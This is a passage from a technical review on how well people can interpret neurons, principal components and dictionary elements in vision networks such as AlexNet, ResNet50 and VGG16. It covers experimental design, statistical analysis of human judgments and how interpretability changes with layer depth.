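The first bracketed expression is large when the right query resembles the strongly activating references. The second is large when the wrong query resembles the weakly activating references, the similarity people use when they answer by elimination. A neuron can therefore score well even if its strongly activating images have nothing in common. A component with fur at one end and wheels at the other can also score well, although it mixes two unrelated features.

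Because the score needs no participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could apply it to more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. They estimate that doing this with people would have cost over a billion dollars. InceptionV1 had the highest average score of the networks. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.54).

The method works for any direction, but the researchers tried it only on neurons and, in an exploratory test, on two kinds of sparse autoencoder. They found no systematic difference between the autoencoders' directions and the original layer, whereas such directions had scored higher than neurons on Klindt and colleagues' index. The two studies used different networks and autoencoders, so their results may not conflict, but a ranking from one score shouldn't be taken as final. Applying the machine interpretability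 score to AlexNet's components and neurons would be an easy next step.

### Where scores and people differ

The machine interpretability score may work for neurons but not for components. The correlation of 0.80 shows that the score separates neurons that people find easy from neurons they find hard. Comparing components with neurons also requires that a component and a neuron with the same score be equally easy for people, which the correlation doesn't establish.

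Scores can also detect patterns that people miss. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces measures that use example images to predict how clear, similar and polysemantic directions will seem to people. In tests, the measures often did better than human participants. According to the paper, calculation can be more reliable than human judgment. This is useful for finding out whether a direction's images have something in common, but a shared pattern doesn't help people understand the direction if they can't see it.

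*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) tested how well people and a network recognized emotional expressions when masks hid part of each image. The network did better when only 6% of the pixels were visible. With more than 45% visible, people made no mistakes, while the network was right about 60% of the time. The choice of interpretability method affected people's accuracy more clearly than the network's, so testing only the network would have given little reason to prefer one method over another.

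### How much variance and accuracy depend on components

Dey and colleagues measured the completeness of components and neurons in AlexNet in two ways, neither of which is meant to predict human judgment. In one, they plotted cumulative explained variance for each layer, with components and neurons in descending order of variance. The components' curves rose much faster. PCA ensures that the components' curve is never lower than the neurons', so only the size of the gap is informative. The gap reflects how strongly the neurons' activations are correlated, since the two curves would be identical if the neurons were uncorrelated.

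In fc1, 42 components explain 80% of the variance, whereas it takes 2,782 neurons to explain the same amount, but the size of this gap depends on the 80% target. *NISP* (2017), a paper on removing unimportant neurons from networks, reports that it takes 2,234 of 4,096 components to explain 95% of the variance in AlexNet's fc2. If fc1 is similar, explaining 95% of its variance would also take thousands of components.

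The curves also leave out the variance that each neuron predicts in the others. In the earlier example, two neurons each had a variance of 5, and their covariance was 4. One neuron explains 50% of the total variance if only its own variance is counted. But its activation also predicts 3.2 of the other neuron's variance of 5 (the squared covariance divided by the first neuron's variance, 16/5). Including this raises the figure to 82%, not far below the first component's 90%.

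For the other measure, Dey and colleagues removed components or neurons from a layer one after another, starting with those of highest variance, and recorded the network's accuracy on ImageNet. Removing components reduced accuracy more than removing neurons in most layers, but not all. This result is more informative than the variance curves because it wasn't guaranteed, since a network's accuracy might not depend on the direction of greatest variance. For instance, if brightness varied a lot but made no difference to the category, removing a brightness component would have little effect on accuracy.

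Removing equal numbers of components and neurons is an uneven comparison, because the first 42 components of fc1 hold 80% of its variance, while 42 average neurons from the top 2,782 hold about 1.2%. Dey and colleagues could instead have removed equal amounts of variance, to test whether the network depends more on components than on neurons or only on variance.

Several neurons can also carry the same information. In the earlier brightness example, each of two neurons had a variance of 1.1, of which 1 came from brightness and 0.1 from noise. After one neuron is removed, brightness still makes up 91% of the other's variance (1/1.1). Removing the first component deletes brightness from both neurons and leaves only noise. Removing a neuron may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly even when the network uses the information that neuron carries.

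The results are very different when a few directions are kept instead of removed. *Diffused redundancy in pretrained representations* (2023) reports that k randomly chosen neurons perform as well as the first k components when they replace the whole layer as input for new tasks. This is possible because a random set of neurons carries much of the information in the neurons left out. Components summarize a layer's variance much better, but they aren't necessarily more useful to a classifier.

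Variance and accuracy don't measure whether people can understand a direction. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves that components maximize its measure of completeness, but only under conditions it calls extremely stringent. In general, the best reconstruction of a middle layer doesn't lead to the highest accuracy at the output. The paper also describes components' lack of human interpretability as a major limitation. The later user study by Dey and colleagues gave some reason to doubt that components lack interpretability in AlexNet.

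### The order in which components form

Chen and Bonner (2026), in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, argue for components on different grounds. They trained ResNet50 networks on ImageNet and computed the components of the fully trained networks. They then measured activations from every epoch (one pass through the training images) along these fixed directions to see when each component emerged.

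The components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch. Those with less variance developed gradually, and some didn't settle until the last epochs. Neurons didn't divide clearly into ones that developed early and ones that developed late. The pattern for components persisted when the researchers added a constraint that made neurons with similar functions cluster together. They conclude that components, not neurons, are the natural basis for understanding what a network learns.

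Components are learned in a consistent order, which someone studying single neurons would miss. But neurons may show no such order because they are mixtures of components. If every neuron combines early components with late ones, every neuron will look partly developed after one epoch and keep changing until the end of training. Random directions would probably show the same pattern, so the result isn't evidence against neurons in particular.

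When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the average machine interpretability score of its neurons rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch and then declined for the rest of training. They suggest that the network first learns simple patterns, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex patterns that people find harder to understand. If so, the principal components with the most variance may also represent mostly simple properties, which would help explain why people found AlexNet's components easy to put in order.

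### Features of the activations or of the network

Some interpretability researchers raise a more basic objection, that the structure PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders find in a layer's activations may come partly from the images rather than from how the network computes.

Suppose a layer represents animals by 50 attributes, such as size and furriness, and the photographs show 1,000 kinds of animal. Each animal's direction is a mixture of the 50 attribute directions. A photograph usually shows only one kind of animal, but that animal has a value for nearly every attribute. A method that looks for rarely active directions, such as a sparse autoencoder, may therefore return one direction per animal, even if the next layer uses only the attributes. PCA would show that 50 dimensions are enough, but its axes would depend on which attributes go together in the photographs. If larger animals tended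 to be less furry, a component might run from small and furry to large with little fur.

The components can thus change while the network stays the same. For example, if two neurons have equal variances, the first component is their sum on images where their covariance is positive and their difference on images where it is negative. Neurons don't have this problem because the architecture fixes them, although the images that illustrate a neuron still depend on the collection. K-means' advantage in an untrained network suggests that the objection matters in practice.

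If ablating a direction lowers accuracy, the network uses information along that direction, but this doesn't show that the network treats the direction as a unit. In the animal example, removing almost any mixture of the 50 attributes would lower accuracy, even if the mixture didn't match any one attribute. Researchers could learn more by fitting PCA to several different collections of images, checking which components reappear, and then testing whether the next layer's weights single out those directions.

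## How the responses are analysed

Experiments with people produce only a list of right and wrong answers, rather than the exact score for each direction that a calculation gives. Before concluding that people understand one basis better than another, researchers have to account for lucky guesses, differences between people and differences between directions.

### Correcting for guesses

In a forced-choice task, 50% correct means that the images told participants nothing useful. A simple model divides the trials into two kinds. In a share k of them, the participant sees the pattern and answers correctly. In the rest, the participant guesses and is right half the time. The accuracy A is then k + (1 − k)/2, which rearranges to

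k = (A − 0.5) / 0.5

In the first experiment by Colin and colleagues, people scored 78.8% on neurons and 83.5% on dictionary elements. Under this model, they answered without guessing in 57.6% of the neuron trials and 67% of the dictionary trials. The gap doubles from 4.7 to 9.4 points, but its margin of error also doubles, so the evidence for a difference is no stronger.

The model is only approximate. People often have a hunch, which is neither knowledge nor a blind guess. Misleading reference images can also push accuracy below 50%, which makes k negative. The 50% baseline may be too low, because people can sometimes answer by elimination. If elimination alone got them to 60%, an accuracy of 78.8% would correspond to (78.8 − 60)/40, or 47%.

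### People and directions both vary

Suppose an experiment tests ten components and ten neurons from one layer. Each direction has a true accuracy, the share of all possible participants who would answer correctly. Suppose these accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.15 within each basis, about the spread that Zimmermann and colleagues saw between neurons in their pilot.

The average of ten such directions has a standard error of 0.15/√10, or 0.047. The gap between two such averages has a standard error of

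√(0.047² + 0.047²) = 0.067

A 10-point gap is therefore only 1.5 standard errors. If the two bases were equally easy on average, a gap at least this large, favouring either basis, would turn up about one time in seven. Recruiting more people doesn't help much, because they would only measure the same 20 directions more precisely.

The table also includes the noise in people's answers, assuming that average accuracy is about 80%, that participants are equally able and that each participant answers once per direction.

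| Experiment | Standard error of the gap | Size of a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ten directions per basis, 22 people | 0.076 | 1.3 standard errors |
| Ten directions per basis, unlimited people | 0.067 | 1.5 standard errors |
| 86 directions per basis, 22 people | 0.026 | 3.9 standard errors |

An error bar computed across participants misses most of this uncertainty. If the ten neurons happen to be unusually hard, everyone's score on neurons falls together, so the spread between people doesn't show it. In the first row, the standard error across participants would be about 0.035, so the 10-point gap would look like 2.8 standard errors, which most researchers would call convincing.

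The bands around Dey and colleagues' AlexNet results are standard errors across the 22 participants, so they show how much the results might change with other people but not with other directions. How much this matters depends on the number of directions in each layer. With 64 per basis and the same spread, the directions would contribute a standard error of only 0.027.

Components did better in all eight of AlexNet's layers, which is some reassurance that the advantage isn't due to chance. If neither basis had an advantage and the layers were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. The layers aren't independent, since each builds on the one before and the same people judged them all. But each layer has its own directions, so the overall advantage is better supported than the gap in any single layer.

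### Which directions the result covers

Uncertainty about directions matters only if the claim extends beyond the directions tested. Dey and colleagues tested only the components and neurons with the most variance, and an error bar across participants is right for a claim about exactly those directions. They also give broader advice about "networks like AlexNet". The relevant sample for that advice is a set of networks, but the human comparison covers only one.

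Zimmermann and colleagues sampled neurons at random so that their results would represent whole networks. They first drew a layer, with each layer equally likely, and then drew a neuron from it. Drawing from all neurons at once would have favoured wide layers. In a network with one layer of 64 neurons and another of 4,096, for example, about 98% of the neurons drawn would come from the larger layer.

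Random sampling suits components less well. In AlexNet's fc1, the first 42 of 4,096 components account for 80% of the variance, and a random sample of ten would have a 90% chance of including none of them. Participants would mostly judge directions that no researcher would choose to study. One compromise is to draw both components and neurons with a probability proportional to their variance. About eight of every ten components drawn would then come from the first 42, but lower-ranked components could still be included.

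### A model of every answer

Researchers can account for people and directions together by modelling each answer instead of averaging first. The usual tool is mixed-effects logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a correct answer. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and log-odds are their natural logarithm. An accuracy of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 80% has odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39. For participant i and direction j, the model is

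log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁Bⱼ + β₂Dⱼ + β₃BⱼDⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of a correct answer. B is 1 for a component and 0 for a neuron, and D is relative depth, from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last. The table gives the meaning of each coefficient, with invented values.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Log-odds for a typical neuron in the first layer | 1.10, or 75% correct |
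| β₁ | Components' advantage in the first layer | 0.29, which puts components at 80% |
| β₂ | Change for neurons from the first layer to the last | 0, so neurons stay at 75% |
| β₃ | Change in the components' advantage from the first layer to the last | 0.81, which puts components at 90% in the last layer |

The terms uᵢ and vⱼ are random intercepts. uᵢ is high for a participant who is good at the task, and vⱼ is high for a direction that is easier than others with the same basis and depth. The model estimates how much each varies. If directions differ a lot and the experiment tested only a few, the margin of error on β₁ widens.

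The interaction coefficient, β₃, measures how the gap between the bases changes with depth. Testing each basis separately for a trend wouldn't show whether the gap changes, because one trend can be statistically significant and the other just miss significance even when the two are almost the same.

However, the answer can depend on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or log-odds. Suppose accuracy rises from 70% to 90% for neurons and from 75% to 95% for components. The gap stays at 5 percentage points, but in log-odds it grows from 0.25 to 0.75, so β₃ is positive. Researchers should therefore report the predicted accuracies as well as the coefficients.

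The model also needs terms that let each layer have its own average accuracy and its own gap between the bases. All directions in a layer share the same depth, so AlexNet has only eight depths however many directions people judge. Without these terms, a peculiarity of conv2 could look like an effect of depth. If the experiment matches each neuron with a dictionary element, as Colin and colleagues did, each pair should also have its own intercept.

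### How many neurons and people to test

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a real difference of a given size. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 86 neurons per network to reach a power of 95% with a significance threshold of 0.01. The pilot, which they ran on themselves and other lab members, showed a ten-point difference, which they considered large enough to matter in practice.

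They chose the number of participants so that each neuron's accuracy would have a standard error of no more than about 0.1, which requires 30 answers per neuron. With 40 trials per person, 86 neurons would have needed 64.5 participants, so they settled on 84 neurons and 63 participants. They computed error bars by repeatedly resampling the neurons' average scores, so the bars reflect differences between neurons.

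Colin and colleagues cite this analysis as the reason for recruiting at least 60 participants per condition. But the analysis determined the number of neurons, and the number of participants followed from the length of a session. Their 80 neurons per network are close to the number required for a gap of about ten points, but they found smaller gaps of 4.7, 8.9 and 4.4 points.

They tested those gaps with the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every participant's score in one group with every score in the other and counts how often the first is higher. The test doesn't require scores to follow a bell curve, which accuracies near 100% seldom do. The first experiment gave z = 3.12. If its 133 participants were split about evenly, a random person from the dictionary group outscored a random person from the neuron group about 66% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The p-values match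 one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, but all three gaps would also be significant in two-sided tests.

These tests treat the participants as a sample but the directions as fixed. If the directions' scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 here too, then with 80 directions per basis each gap would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the three gaps would be 2.0, 3.8 and 1.9 standard errors. The standard errors may be smaller than this, because some of the variation could cancel within the matched pairs. But the first two experiments used the same ResNet50 neurons, so VGG16 provides the only independent sample of directions. The advantage of dictionary elements is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the tests on participants suggest.

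### Practice trials, catch trials and exclusions

Online participants sometimes click at random, which pulls every score towards 50% and shrinks the gap between bases. Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people and analysed the responses of 392. Each of the 392 had answered at least five of nine practice trials and at least four of five catch trials correctly, and had finished within three standard deviations of the average time. Catch trials are obvious questions mixed in with the real ones to check that people are paying attention.

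The catch trials screen out more guessers than the practice trials do. Someone who guesses throughout has a 50% chance of passing the practice trials, a 19% chance of passing the catch trials, and a 9% chance of passing both. If the 89 excluded people had all been guessing, including them in the first experiment at the same rate would have reduced the gap from 4.7 points to about 3.8.

Zimmermann and colleagues also rejected people who chose the same screen position in more than 90% of trials or spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions. They kept recruiting until 63 people had passed for each network and type of reference image.

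Exclusions can distort a comparison if they remove different kinds of people from the two groups. If practice trials use neurons for one group and components for the other, and the neurons are harder, more of the weaker participants will fail in the neuron group and be excluded. This raises that group's average and makes neurons look easier than they are. Giving both groups the same practice and catch trials would avoid this, and reporting exclusions separately for each group would show whether it had happened.

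### Testing many differences at once

With a threshold of 0.05, a single test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. If researchers tested each of AlexNet's eight layers separately, the chance of at least one such error would be about 34%, assuming independent tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/8, or about 0.006. Zimmermann and colleagues planned with a threshold of 0.01 so that they could run up to five tests. Colin and colleagues corrected their tests of whether accuracy changes with depth.

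Comparing nine networks in pairs takes 36 tests, and the Bonferroni correction is very strict with that many. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore used the Holm correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. This limits false alarms as well as Bonferroni does but misses fewer real differences.

Singling out the largest gaps also tends to exaggerate them, because a layer can stand out partly by chance. The gaps in conv2, fc1 and fc2 would probably be somewhat smaller if someone repeated the AlexNet experiment. The mixed-effects model reduces both problems by estimating one interaction from all the layers instead of testing each layer separately.

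### What accuracy can miss

Even when accuracy is measured precisely, people can misunderstand what a direction represents. Oikarinen et al. say the forced-choice task roughly measures AUC, which here is the probability that an image that activates a neuron fits a description better than one that doesn't, with ties counted as half.

One sanity check makes a neuron's correct description too broad by adding random images until it covers twice as many. A reliable measure should then give the description a lower score. In the experiments, the score dropped noticeably for 99.8% of neurons with IoU but for only 59% with AUC. AUC did pass the opposite check, which removes half of the correct images.

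The problem arises with rare patterns. Suppose a neuron responds only to birds in flight, which appear in 1% of photographs, and a participant thinks it responds to all birds, which appear in 2%. If the wrong option is a random photograph that doesn't activate the neuron, it will show a perched bird only about 1% of the time. The participant has to guess in those trials but is right in all the others, so their accuracy is 99.5%, even though the IoU between their idea and the neuron's actual behaviour is 0.5.

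This would bias a comparison of bases only if people formed overly broad ideas more often for one basis than for the other. Experimenters could check for this by using harder wrong options, such as perched birds. They could also ask people to predict a direction's activation on a range of images and correlate the predictions with the actual activations. Correlation passed both of Oikarinen et al.'s sanity checks and was the best of their measures at recognizing correct descriptions of neurons whose meaning was already known.

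### Combining ratings from several people

In forced-choice tasks, experimenters know the right answer because they have measured the activations. If participants describe directions in words instead, someone has to judge which images fit each description, and those judgments can be wrong.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) tested descriptions from five automatic methods on 100 random neurons from each of two networks. For each description, crowd workers marked which of 90 photographs contained the concept, with two workers judging each photograph. The researchers then correlated the marks with the neuron's activations. The only method designed to explain the whole range of activations, rather than just the highest, did best.

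A later version of the study used three raters per photograph and combined their answers with Bayes' rule, which also takes into account how rare the concept is and how often people make mistakes:

odds that the concept is present = prior odds × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes − no)

Here η is the error rate, and the exponent is the number of yes answers minus the number of no answers. Suppose a concept appears in 5% of photographs and raters are wrong 20% of the time. If two of three raters say yes, a majority vote counts the concept as present, but by Bayes' rule the odds that it is present are 0.053 × 4, or 0.21, which is a probability of only 17%. If all three say yes, the probability rises to 77%.

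Agreement between the crowd workers was low, at 0.27 for ResNet50 and 0.19 for a vision transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between three of the researchers was 0.77 on a separate set of images. The correlations changed considerably with the method of combining ratings, but the same description method came first each time. If researchers asked people to name AlexNet's components and neurons, and collected and combined the ratings for both in the same way, the difference between the two scores would probably be more reliable than either score alone.

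## How interpretability changes with layer depth

An average over a whole network can hide large differences between its layers. Depth might affect how well people understand neurons and principal components, and it might also affect the gap between the two. Both could become much easier to understand while the gap stayed the same. A researcher deciding which layers to describe with components needs to know the gap at each layer, but most layer-by-layer results cover only neurons.

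### Neurons from early to late layers

In the standard forced-choice task, people's accuracy on neurons varies little with depth. Borowski and colleagues found reasonably high accuracy across most layers of InceptionV1. Images for early layers mostly showed stripes, colours and textures, while those for later layers tended to show objects or their parts. People could match both kinds without being told which layer a neuron came from.

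Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the 2023 scores of the neurons they tested in each layer, then computed the rank correlation between these averages and relative depth. The correlation was between −0.16 and 0.28 and not significant for seven of the nine networks. The exceptions were the two networks trained on 400 million captioned images, with correlations of 0.39 for a ResNet and 0.64 for a vision transformer. The same designs trained on ImageNet had correlations of 0.16 and 0.26. The researchers suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early layers harder.

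For the ResNets, this contrast is weaker than it looks. The difference between 0.39 and 0.16 is only about 1.1 standard errors if each correlation is based on about 43 layers, the number of layers covered by the set of ResNet50 neurons that Colin and colleagues later reused.

Human descriptions of neurons show a clearer change with depth. Zhou and colleagues used short descriptions of neurons in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. People had written each description based on the image patches that activated the neuron most. They counted a neuron as interpretable if other raters accepted its description. The last column shows how often crowd workers agreed with the descriptions in a separate vote.

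| Layer | Interpretable neurons | Colour or texture | Object, part or scene | Positive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 55 | 2 | 82% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 98 | 26 | 76% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 108 | 137 | 83% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 91 | 158 | 82% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 35 | 151 | 91% |

(The few remaining interpretable neurons responded to materials.)

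Zhou and colleagues infer from the high agreement in conv5 that people easily identify high-level concepts but find lower-level ones, particularly textures, harder to label. Their figures only partly support this. In conv5, descriptions of texture neurons got 96% positive votes, compared with 90% for object neurons. Texture neurons in conv1 got only 68%. So texture neurons seem easier to describe in conv5 than in conv1, perhaps because conv5's patches are much larger and show more of the texture. The comparison is rough, since conv5 had only 23 texture neurons and conv1 only 19.

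Automatic matching to labelled concepts also finds more object and scene neurons in the later layers of AlexNet, VGG16, InceptionV1 and ResNet152. But the number of different concepts a layer matches is a poor measure of how easy its neurons are to understand, because the labels cover 584 objects but only 11 colours and 47 textures. An early layer with a perfect neuron for every colour and texture would match only 58 concepts.

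The count also depends on how many neurons a layer has. *Network Dissection* describes an AlexNet with its fully connected layers removed and conv5 widened from 256 neurons to 768. The wider layer matched many more concepts, although the network classified places about as accurately as before. Zhou and colleagues found that widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few new concepts.

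A correlation with depth could also miss a dip in the middle of a network. *Prune and distill* (Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the activations of single VGG16 neurons reveal about the image patch in their receptive field, using 1,500 photographs and a sample of 250 neurons per layer. Information about brightness fell with depth. Information about contrast peaked in the third convolutional layer and information about edge orientation in the fifth, and both later dropped below the level in an untrained network. Information about which object was present emerged sharply in the late layers.

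Neurons in the middle of VGG16 may therefore be hard to describe, because they no longer track simple properties closely and don't yet identify objects. If accuracy fell from 85% in early layers to 70% in the middle and then returned to 85%, its correlation with depth would be close to zero. Muratore and colleagues didn't test whether people find the middle neurons harder to describe. Researchers could check for a dip by adding a squared depth term to their model.

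### The gap between components and neurons in AlexNet

Dey and colleagues provide the only layer-by-layer comparison of components and neurons with human participants. The gap in interpretability did not grow steadily with depth. The three largest gaps were in conv2, fc1 and fc2, which are the second, sixth and seventh of AlexNet's eight layers. Their average position is 5, close to the average of 4.5 for all eight layers.

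AlexNet also changes from convolutional to fully connected layers after conv5, so the effects of depth and layer type are difficult to separate. In a model that included only depth, the gap might appear to grow just because fc1 and fc2 come late. Within each layer type, the gap doesn't grow towards the end. It was largest in the second of the five convolutional layers, and smaller in the last fully connected layer than in the other two.

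Components may have their largest advantage in the layers where neurons are hardest to understand. In the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied, conv2 had the lowest share of interpretable neurons and the lowest agreement about descriptions. In the naming test by Gale and colleagues, about 3% of fc1's neurons passed, compared with 59% of fc3's. The higher pass rate in fc3 would explain why it isn't among the layers where components have the largest advantage.

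But conv5 doesn't fit this account, because only about 4% of its neurons passed the same test, so its gap should have been about as large as fc1's. The descriptions of conv2 neurons also come from a network trained on places rather than ImageNet. To test the idea, researchers would have to use a separate task to measure how well people understand the neurons. If they used the neurons' scores from the ordering task, a layer where neurons scored low by chance would automatically show a large gap.

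### Whether the dictionary advantage grows with depth

Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of dictionary elements over neurons increases in deeper layers. In their experiments with matched image categories, they correlated each direction's accuracy with its relative depth. After a Bonferroni correction, the correlation was significant in both networks for dictionary elements but not for neurons.

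However, these separate trend tests don't show that the two correlations differ. In VGG16, the correlation for neurons had a p-value of 0.04 and missed significance only because of the correction. Without it, both of VGG16's correlations would have been significant, and the argument would no longer apply to that network.

A direct test compares the two correlations with each other. Fisher's transformation, artanh r, puts correlations on a scale where their sampling error doesn't depend on their size. The test statistic is

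z = (artanh r₁ − artanh r₂) / √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

For ResNet50, the transformed correlations are 0.365 and 0.090. With about 80 directions in each basis, the standard error of their difference is 0.161, so z is about 1.7.

| Network | Correlation for dictionary elements | Correlation for neurons | z for the difference | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 1.7 | 0.09 |
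| VGG16 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.34 |

Neither difference is significant at the 0.05 level, though both are in the predicted direction. Combining them with equal weight gives a z of 1.9 and a p-value of about 0.06. The claim may well be right, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the p-value of 0.001 for dictionary elements in ResNet50 suggests.

This test treats the two sets of directions as independent samples, although each neuron has a partner from the same layer. If easy neurons tend to have easy partners, the test overstates the uncertainty. For example, if partners' scores had a correlation of 0.3, a paired version of the test would give a z of about 2.0 for ResNet50 and 1.1 for VGG16. ResNet50's result would then be barely significant, so the conclusion depends on this correlation, which researchers could easily compute from the scores.

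A correlation depends on how much scores vary as well as on how fast they rise with depth, so comparing correlations also doesn't quite answer the question. Suppose accuracy rises by 12 points from the first layer to the last in both bases, so the gap stays the same. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points for dictionary elements and 20 for neurons, and the depths are evenly spread, the correlations are 0.35 and 0.17. They would differ only because the neurons' scores are more scattered.

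It would be better to subtract each neuron's accuracy from its partner's and regress the difference on depth:

dⱼ = γ₀ + γ₁Dⱼ + εⱼ

Here dⱼ is the dictionary element's advantage in pair j, Dⱼ is the pair's relative depth, and εⱼ is the variation that depth doesn't explain. The slope γ₁ is the change in that advantage from the start of the network to the end. Subtracting within pairs removes the effect of anything that makes both directions equally easy or hard. The margin of error should also account for pairs that share a layer, especially in VGG16, where the 80 pairs came from only 11 layers.

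We can roughly estimate the result of this regression for ResNet50. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points in both bases and the depths are evenly spread, the reported correlations imply that accuracy rises with depth by about 18 points for dictionary elements and 5 for neurons. The gap would grow by 13 points, which is more than its average size of 8.9. But if scores within pairs are unrelated, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points, so the gap could have grown by as much as 29 points or shrunk by as much as 3.

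A larger experiment would narrow this range. If the true correlations are 0.35 and 0.09, about 210 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference with Fisher's test.

### Late directions that respond to one class

Some of the rise in interpretability with depth may occur because participants take a shortcut and judge images by category. In an example from Colin and colleagues, a neuron responds to fish scales, but participants can choose the fish without noticing the scales.

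Matching the image categories probably prevents this shortcut least well in late layers, where the most class-selective directions are likely to be. If a neuron responds strongly to nearly every fish, few or no fish will be among its weakly activating photographs, so the images have to be matched on a broader category, which would leave the shortcut available.

This would make both bases look easier to understand in deeper layers. It would also widen the gap between them if dictionary elements isolate single classes that neurons mix together. Part of that advantage would be real, because a direction that responds only to fish is more coherent than one that responds to fish and lamps. But people's accuracy would overstate how well they know which part or property of a fish matters. Researchers could check this by repeating the regression using only the pairs whose photographs came from exactly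 matching categories.

### Larger receptive fields and wider layers

VGG16's receptive fields grow from 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer to the whole image in the last ones. Participants in the forced-choice studies see whole photographs, so for an early neuron they have to find a fine pattern that may have little to do with the main subject, while for a late neuron the pattern is often the subject itself. This should make later layers easier to understand for both neurons and principal components. It doesn't obviously change the gap between the two, because a principal component is a mixture of neurons from the same layer and has the same receptive field as they do.

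The AlexNet study's crops avoid this problem but add another difference between layers, because people see tiny patches for conv1 and whole photographs for fc1. Tiny patches may be easy to order by brightness for both single neurons and principal components, in which case components could not do much better than neurons in conv1.

Later layers also tend to have more neurons, which could affect the gap. A wider layer can spread each pattern over more neurons, so dictionary elements and components would have more neurons to recombine. Choosing a fixed number of directions by variance is also more selective in a wider layer. The top 64 neurons would be two-thirds of the 96 in conv1 but only 1.6% of the 4,096 in fc1.

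Width can't be the only reason neurons become easier to understand with depth. The vision transformer trained on captioned images had the strongest trend of the nine networks, and the layers that Zimmermann and colleagues tested in it don't get wider with depth. VGG16 would be a good network for testing whether width explains the gap between principal components and neurons, since its last six convolutional layers all have 512 neurons. If the gap grew across those six layers, width couldn't be the cause.

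### Changes in the dimensionality of activations

The number of directions needed to describe a layer's activations also changes with depth. Intrinsic dimension measures how many independent ways the activations can vary, even if they lie along a curved surface. Muratore and colleagues describe earlier work on convolutional networks in which intrinsic dimension consistently rises over the first layers and then falls strongly. They found a similar rise and fall in recordings from the visual cortex of rats.

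A low intrinsic dimension could help components, because a few of them might then cover most of what a layer does. This fits the large gaps in fc1 and fc2 but not conv2, an early layer where the pattern would predict a rising dimension and a smaller advantage. Intrinsic dimension is also an imperfect guide to how well PCA works. In the earlier example of a turning edge, the activations at a fixed contrast trace a loop with an intrinsic dimension of 1, but PCA needs two components to describe it.

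AlexNet alone can't show which of these changes matters, because receptive field, width, layer type and dimensionality all vary across its eight layers. Researchers would need to compare components and neurons in several networks where these properties change at different depths. ResNet50 would help because its only fully connected layer is the output, so if the gap between components and neurons grew through its earlier layers, a change of layer type couldn't be the cause.
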